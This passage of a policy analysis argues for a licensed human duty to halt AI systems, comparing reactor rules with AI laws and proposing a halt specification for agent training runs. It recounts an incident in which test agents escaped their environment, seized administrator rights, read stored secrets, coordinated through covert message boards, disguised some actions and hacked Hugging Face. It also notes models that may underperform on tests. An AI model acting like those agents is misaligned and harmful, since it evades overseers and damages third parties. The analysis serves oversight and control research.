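At an American reactor, a single operator may shut down the reactor in an emergency, and the company must find out what happened before restarting it. No AI law described here includes both rules. A few let a public authority order a company to stop an AI service, and the European Union will soon require some systems to have a stop function and a person with authority to use it. But none of these laws requires that person to stop the system in defined circumstances or specifies who may restart it.

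### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Article 14(4)(e) requires the supplier of such a system to give the person overseeing it a "stop" button or similar way to interrupt it, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

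Neither duty applies yet. The EU had planned to start most of the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026, but postponed them in amendments that took effect in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 14 will give the overseer the ability to stop the system, and Article 26 will give them permission to do so. The duty to stop using it falls on the deployer, which must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national authority if it has "reason to consider" that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when people use it as instructed. In a company, that decision could easily belong to a manager who never watches the system. Neither article specifies when the overseer should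 stop the system, or prevents a manager from overruling an overseer who has stopped it.

Much of the evidence comes from the supplier, which writes the instructions that the deployer checks the system against. Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that the Act gives deployers no independent way to find the risks they must act on. A nuclear company also drafts its reactor's operating limits, but the NRC reviews them before any operator has to rely on them.

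A national authority that finds that a system presents a risk can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and can act itself if the company doesn't. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. The European Commission can also require the maker of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these authorities has any power over the Article 14 stop button, and a system could do its damage within minutes, long before a 15-working-day deadline passes.

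### Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea's provision is closer to an emergency power. Under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, in its current form since 2020, the head of any central government agency may ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" of an AI service, but only when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company does not decide whether this condition is met, and it must comply unless it has good cause not to.

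Under this article, the science minister may publish standards for a shutdown function and recommend that companies adopt them, but cannot require them to. An agency could therefore demand that a company shut down a system that has no shutdown function. Perez also doubts that the power to demand a shutdown would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and no dedicated body supports it.

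Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, doesn't fix this. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The newer law mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

### The American bill and the export order

The United States has no AI-specific law that lets anyone order a running system to stop, but the government once stopped two models through export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both made by the American developer Anthropic. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

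According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. This was a sensible way to restart and resembles a post-trip review, but no law on AI set the conditions for restarting or specified who had to be satisfied that they were met.

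The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government the power to order an AI model shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The largest developers would have to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut it down. After certain defined incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports a penalty of up to $20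 million per violation.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a federal appeals court could then review the order. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. For operators, the bill has the same gap as the EU's rules. The decision belongs to a cabinet member who acts after the incident, and Perez describes no duty for the person on shift.

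The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. On 6 August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass it that year (Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In early October it had not become law.

### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, treaties, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement about stopping an AI system in only seven. These include the EU's Act, two from Korea and one from Vietnam, and the other three are narrower.

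| Law | Who stops it | On what evidence | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (in force March 2026) | Developers and providers must; state agencies may require it | A serious incident | The system |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must; regulators may order it | Illegal content; for regulators, a refusal to correct or a serious case | The content, or the service |
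| China, rules on human-like AI (July 2026) | Providers must; regulators may order it | A major security threat; for regulators, a refusal to correct or a serious case | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act (August 2026) | The provider must revoke a customer's software licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the label that marks content as AI-made | That customer's use |

The count of seven out of forty slightly understates what the law covers. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem, and about a dozen are voluntary standards, principles or company policies, which could not have contained a binding duty. Perez also left out rules for activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes. California's motor vehicle department needed no AI law to suspend the driverless permits of the taxi company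 Cruise in 2023, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian.

What the seven cover is a bigger problem than how many there are. Perez counts six places where an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can be stopped: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the model's owner stops the model from producing output, instructions the model has already issued may still go through, and if the user cuts off one tool, the program may try another. No law in force requires a halt at several of these places together, and none covers the servers, processors or power supply.

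The EU AI Act doesn't define "safe state", and the term is hard to define for an AI agent. After a trip, a reactor crew knows that the remaining job is to remove decay heat. A stopped agent may leave behind sent messages, payments and half-changed records, which someone then has to identify.

None of the forty specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence, either. Aviation law shows that such rules are possible. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before it had established their cause. It lifted the order in November 2020 but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again.

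### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Most of Perez's study is about what happens in practice. It uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, run by a non-profit organisation. Perez took the database's 1,480 incidents as of May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Each model used the database's summary and up to eight news reports per incident, without seeing the other's answers. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

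In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80%), the system was not stopped. In the other 241, companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest equivalent to a reactor's protection system, stopped it in only 32.

Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 cases. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. He attributed 506 of these to missing legal authority and 126 to missing technology. Among agents and other autonomous systems, missing technology was more common, with 30 cases compared with five for missing legal authority. Half of those 30 cases involved vehicles.

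#### How far to trust the numbers

The 80% is not the chance that an attempt to stop an AI system will fail, because the database collects things that went wrong and probably omits stops that worked without incident.

The coding is also rough. Before Perez resolved their differences, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. He settled the disagreements fairly, either himself or by rules he had fixed beforehand, and when neither gave an answer he chose the one that weakened his own thesis. But when he checked 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that the coding is right.

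Some of the categories are also hard to apply consistently. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete is not a stop. A shopping centre that took its security robots off patrol days after one hit a small child therefore counts as "no stop". Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018 counts as a stop, though it is hard to see how the two cases differ.

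The finding that authority is missing more often than technology depends heavily on one rule. Perez coded harms from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps by definition. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases, so the finding is mostly about deepfakes and similar content. Leaving those cases out lowers the legal share from 80% to 58% (175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones), and counting them as technical lowers it to 28%. Perez reports this dependence openly. He also tested a milder change, which affected only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement, and the legal share stayed at 68% or above.

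The 340 unused stops are the most relevant to a duty to halt, though the coders disagreed most about whether a stop was "available" or "absent". In a typical case, a company could have switched off its own system but had no obligation to. An obligation might have helped, but it doesn't guarantee action. Perez quotes a Flight Safety Foundation finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one.

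### Qualified operators at process plants

Companies that run refineries and chemical plants have had to answer the same questions, though their operators do not hold individual federal licences. Stopping a plant abruptly can do harm, as it can with an AI agent. A plant holds hot, pressurised or reacting material, and cutting the power at the wrong moment may release it, so operators usually have to shut the plant down in a set order.

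American federal rules require a plant's written procedures to assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". The employer trains them and decides who qualifies. Other employees who see the danger first have a weaker right. They may refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but refusing leaves the process running. The Supreme Court recognised this right in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

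California narrowed the gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Since October 2017, a state rule has required refinery companies to let any employee recommend shutting down all or part of a process that poses a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator who runs that unit order the shutdown. Someone on shift can therefore make the decision, as at a reactor. But, as Perez describes it, the rule does not specify when the operator must use this authority, so it is weaker than FitzPatrick's standing order. It also separates the person who notices the danger from the person who decides, whereas FitzPatrick gave the control operator both jobs.

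Government inspectors have less power than the operator in charge. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Labor Secretary has to ask a court to do it. The environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court isn't practicable.

All of this depends on someone recognising the danger. In 2014, a toxic gas release killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. Control room staff received several alarms but blamed them on a familiar, minor problem.

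### Whether anyone licenses AI operators

None of the provisions Perez reproduces from the seven binding instruments creates a personal licence for people who run AI systems. The EU's Article 26 comes closest. It requires the overseer to be competent and trained, but the deployer judges whether they are, and the article requires no public examination or licence that a regulator could withdraw. Korea's newer law requires providers of "high-impact" AI to assign people to manage and oversee it, but also lets the company choose them.

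Perez was looking for powers to stop AI, so he could have missed a licensing scheme that has no stop provision. The rules he excluded may also matter, because someone who supervises an AI system in a car or an aircraft may well hold a personal licence, although it is a licence to drive or fly.

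## Could AI operators hold a licensed duty to halt?

An AI company could copy much of the nuclear arrangement fairly soon. It could build a command that stops a run, put someone on duty who may use it without asking permission, and give the restart decision to other people. A personal licence would require a new law and a regulator able to examine candidates. Setpoints are the hardest part to copy, because engineers can detect an unauthorised network connection but can't yet measure most of the dangerous behaviour that might have caused it.

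### Seven parts and their AI counterparts

A developer runs its models in three main settings. During a training run, the model's behaviour is still changing, and it often practises as an agent with access to software tools. Tests before release count as training here. Training runs and these tests often lack the safeguards of a finished product, as OpenAI explained in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident. In an internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, for example to write code. In a public service, customers use it.

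| At a reactor | Training run or test | Internal deployment | Public service | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined controls | Command that ends the run and withdraws the agents' access | The same, plus access to company systems | Switch for the model, one feature or one customer | For a single run or service, but not reliably for every copy of a model |
| A person at them at all times | Engineer on shift with live monitors | The same | Operations staff on shift | OpenAI has staff on call, which is weaker |
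| Measurable limits | Network connections, access rights, computing power | Changes to company systems | Requests that a filter flags | For access and computing power, but not for intentions |
| Automatic trip | Halt of the whole run | Block on a risky action | Refusal of a request | For single requests; OpenAI is building one for whole tests |
| Known safe state | Run stopped, logs saved, credentials withdrawn | Half-finished work found and undone | Users moved to an older model or a person | Fairly clear for training, unclear elsewhere |
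| Personal licence | None | None | None | No |
| Separate restart decision | Review before the run resumes | Review before staff regain access | Staged return to customers | Where a company chooses it |

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes pausing a single training run as technically simple and expects most of the delay to come from getting permission. Stopping one model everywhere is harder. OpenAI began halting its tests on 19 July 2026, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work on the family of models involved. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another saved copy from the same family that staff had missed. OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests by type of work, agent or task, which would be closer to a reactor's trip switch.

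A reactor always has a licensed person at its controls. OpenAI's on-call staff answered the alerts in June and July, even though the three that led them to investigate all came on weekends. But an on-call engineer has to learn the situation after an alert arrives, whereas a reactor operator has been watching the panel for hours. Watching agents would also be harder than watching a panel. Using OpenAI's records, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days during the July incident. That is about ten a minute, day and night, which is faster than any person can read, so the operator would have to rely on another AI system to pick out what matters.

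Public AI services already have a rough equivalent of the automatic trip. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Perez. Such a filter stops one exchange and leaves the service running. OpenAI's planned automatic halt for tests would page staff and end the whole run if they didn't respond within a short time. This reverses the order at a reactor, where the protection system acts first and the operator backs it up.

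OpenAI's main new alarm is software that checks each model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The operator and the automatic halt would both depend on those records, which are not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their own actions, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A falsified record could mislead the software and the operator together, which would be a common-cause failure. The operator therefore needs some evidence that the agents can't write to, such as network logs kept on separate machines.

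Stopping a training run does little harm. The company loses time, but it can save a copy of the model and continue later. The closest equivalent to a reactor's decay heat is what agents leave behind, which still has to be dealt with after the shutdown. After halting the tests in July, OpenAI's staff also had to end six groups of programs that agents had started, delete 22 administrator accounts they had created, and disable 311 software repositories they had used for messages. On 19 July, agents in one test had regained administrator rights with material left by agents in earlier tests, so stopping the model alone would not have brought the system to a safe state.

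No country covered so far licenses AI operators, and the United States seems unlikely to start soon. Perez notes that the executive order on AI signed in June 2026 declines to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The order is about models rather than the people who run them, but a government that won't license models will probably not hurry to license their operators.

### Which limits could have a number

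To choose a reactor's trip setpoint, engineers calculate the pressure or temperature that would cause damage, estimate how fast the reading could climb, and set the trip early enough for the control rods to drop in time. Each step relies on a tested theory of how the plant behaves, and AI developers have no comparable theory linking measurements of an AI system to harm.

A limit on the computing power used to train a model is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of several kinds of limit. They saw no technical obstacle to limiting computing power, but thought that limits on a model's capabilities still needed significant work.

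Companies' own safety policies have tried to define dangerous capabilities. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse found that only xAI had named the tests it would use, and even xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response. She suggested requiring staff to report a capability at a level well below the one at which work must stop. Similarly, reactor alarms normally sound before the reactor trips.

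The tests are also weak because some models can tell a test from real use and might underperform on purpose during the test, whereas water pressure doesn't change because someone is measuring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making a model reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If he is right, nobody can responsibly choose a setpoint for deception or hidden goals.

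False alarms are a problem even for behaviour that software can detect. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If a test used 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the test would produce three false alarms on average. If any alarm stopped the whole test, about 95% of harmless tests would end early, compared with about 3% if the monitor wrongly flagged one agent in a million. Requiring two monitors to agree would help, as voting does at a reactor, but two monitors built from similar models might well miss the same things.

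A regulator could begin with a cruder number based on the industry's past record rather than a calculation of risk. The NRC set its white limit for scrams this way, and an AI regulator could do the same with the rate at which monitors flag a developer's runs. That would identify unusual developers but not necessarily dangerous ones, and if every developer's agents misbehaved at a similar rate, that rate would count as normal.

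### Proposals for emergency stops

Of the published plans, Hastings-Woodhouse's is closest to a control room rule. It covers a scenario in which the US government takes over development of AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have a training run halted at once. A designated senior colleague would carry out the halt, and the post would rotate. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had become good at persuading people.

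The person who asked for the halt might then have an hour to justify it in a report to the project's compliance and risk teams. A credible threat would go to the board and a senior government official within a few more hours, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The board would make the final decision on restarting, after the technical team had made a case, supported by evidence, that it was safe to continue.

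Hastings-Woodhouse took parts of this from other industries. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it, airlines train junior crew to speak up, and many construction and manufacturing firms have "stop work authority" programmes that let any worker refuse a dangerous job. She also borrowed the NRC's process for handling technical dissent, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews the dispute.

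Her proposal gives more people the power to halt than reactor rules do, because only licensed staff may use a reactor's trip switch. But it also makes a worried person go through a colleague to reach the switch. If the colleague starts asking whether the halt is necessary, the worried person is now asking for permission. The plan also gives staff the power to halt without a duty to use it.

The difference matters because people with the power to stop something often leave it to others. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Perez describes how riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The riders weren't trained engineers, but a named person with a duty to act would have had less reason to assume that someone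 else was dealing with it.

Other proposals cover the equipment and legal powers that an operator might need. Perez recommends a legal duty to keep a working means of stopping an agent at every place where someone can halt it, emergency powers over the companies that supply the computers, and backup arrangements for stops that fail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development worldwide if governments decide to. This would apply to the whole industry and do little for an engineer worried about a single run.

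### A specification for a training run with agents

The table below is an invented example in the format of a reactor's technical specifications. It applies whenever a model under development works as an agent with software tools, during training or testing. "Halt" means stopping the agents' programs, withdrawing their credentials and blocking new launches, while keeping the logs and a saved copy of the model.

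| Limit | Required action | Time allowed | Who acts | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent connects to anything outside the approved list | Halt every run in the same environment | At once | Operator, or automatic halt after 5 minutes without a response | Review leader and independent safety engineer, both agreeing |
| No agent has administrator rights | Halt every run in the same environment | At once | As above | As above |
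| Agents meant to be isolated don't exchange messages | Halt the runs involved, unless the operator shows that the alarm is false | 30 minutes | As above | As above |
| Separate logs and alarms are working | Repair them or pause the runs | 2 hours | Operator | Operator, after testing the repair |
| Operator has no serious doubt that the agents are contained | Halt every run in doubt | At once | Operator alone | Review leader and independent safety engineer, both agreeing |

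The 30 minutes come from OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts. Paged staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within that time that the alarm is false. The five minutes and two hours are guesses. The repair time serves the same purpose as the 48 hours a reactor crew has to fix one of a trip breaker's two opening devices. The last row copies FitzPatrick's instruction to shut down when the reactor's safety is in jeopardy, and depends as heavily on judgement.

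A manager could ask for the review to start sooner but could not cancel a halt. The review leader and the safety engineer would come from outside the team whose run had been halted. They would have to explain why the agents behaved as they did and how the agents got past the controls, and both explanations would have mattered in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full ability. Agents looking for ways to pass the test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part.

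Hugging Face detected the intrusion with security software that uses a language model to sort serious signals from routine ones, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff contained the intruders without knowing whose they were. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. The attack was already fading by then. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs by the morning of the 12th.

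OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In its first public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. OpenAI's staff had already had several reasons to halt their own tests.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff had in front of them | What they did | Under the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
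| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | No halt appears in the company's account | Halt at once |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using a shared software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required | Halt within 30 minutes |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of that service | Took the service offline and withdrew credentials, then resumed tests on 7 July | Halt at once, with no restart before a review |
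| 8–13 July | No alert in the company's account | Nothing | Automatic halt, if a monitor had caught the connections |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert about unusual activity in internal accounts | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 | Halt by 12:33 unless proved false |

The decision of 27 June is the best argument for a duty to halt. The on-call staff had found the message board two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and they could choose how to respond. A rule against communication between isolated agents would have removed that choice. The published account does not give their reasons or name anyone they consulted, so readers cannot tell whether schedule pressure played a part. Outsiders did not examine the decision either, because OpenAI asked the independent investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked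 Hugging Face* (2026).

The restart on 7 July resembles the one at Salem after 22 February 1983. OpenAI's staff fixed the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of incident response did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating through a message board, although responders had linked the board to the test on 27 June. Within a day of the restart, agents had found another flaw and set up a new board. A halt on 27 June followed by a similar restart might only have delayed the attack.

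On 19 July, OpenAI made its first halts five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. A halt at 12:33 would have come before both. Responders could not have known from the alert alone how serious the activity was, which is a good reason for a rule that halts the run if the deadline passes without an answer.

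The specification catches this incident partly because it was written afterwards, with the incident in mind. The LaSalle standing order had the same advantage. It is unknown how often the rules would have stopped harmless tests, and a rule that did so daily would soon be dropped. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company made the estimate itself, already knowing the outcome. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took a harsher view of the same report, stressing warnings the company missed or did not act on.

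### Arguments for the duty, and objections to it

Attaching the duty to halt to a named post makes it clear who must act. The response plan OpenAI is drafting involves specialists in alignment, safety, security and model training, because agents' misbehaviour doesn't fit neatly into any one team's work. Those specialists should certainly determine what happened and whether to resume, but assembling them on a Sunday takes time, and an operator could halt the agents before they meet.

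Critics can object that an AI system may do damage faster than anyone can react. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared a burst of rapid AI self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Hastings-Woodhouse regards a takeoff within hours or even minutes as speculative but not ruled out. Reactors handle fast events with automatic trips and leave slower and stranger cases to the operator. The July attack was a slow case. Its warning signs built up over two months, and it lasted days. But the analogy is weakest for the fastest events, because most reactors also lose power by themselves as they heat up, and AI systems have no known equivalent property.

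A halt may also miss copies running elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres, but doubt that anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. The measures they list for that case include cutting parts of the power grid. An operator's duty to halt can help before a system spreads but not much afterwards, so the specification's first limit is on connections outside the approved list rather than on harm already done.

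Halting a public service can hurt the people who rely on it. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers lost one they had been using for defence. Hugging Face had a similar, smaller problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its attack records because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to run a freely available model on its own computers instead. For public services, halting could work more like lowering a reactor's power than shutting it down. The operator could switch off one feature or move users to an older model, and keep the full halt for the worst cases. A duty that started with training runs and tests would avoid most of this problem, because halting those would delay the company's work without affecting customers.

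The lack of operating experience is a more serious difficulty. The NRC can estimate the risk of a trip because it has decades of event reports, whereas AI companies have a handful of detailed accounts, mostly their own. The people who began drafting the American standard for running nuclear plants in 1969 had only about a decade of commercial operation to learn from, so rules can begin before the record is complete, but the record does have to be started. METR, a research organisation that took part in the July investigation, has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access these inquiries would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved.

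Someone could also misuse the power to halt, for example a spy trying to slow a rival's project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk and limits it by requiring senior agreement for any pause longer than an hour. Her alternative lets staff only request a pause, with a quick review, but that brings back the delay. Under the specification, a saboteur could stop a run until two reviewers had looked at it, and would leave a record of doing so.

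*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reported that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. A halt should therefore work through equipment that the system can't reach.

A personal licence also raises the question of what an examiner would test. Reactor candidates learn procedures based on decades of analysis and practise on simulators that copy their plant. An AI examiner could test whether a candidate knows the limits, can use the halt command and will use it under pressure. Replays of real incidents could serve as a simulator, and OpenAI has already shared over a thousand transcripts from July with the outside investigators. But nobody could yet test whether a candidate can recognise a deceptive model, because there is no agreed right answer. A licence issued today would mostly certify that its holder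 knows the company's rules. That knowledge matters, as the Hanbit crew's ignorance of their own rules showed, but a company could train and test its operators on its rules without waiting for a regulator.
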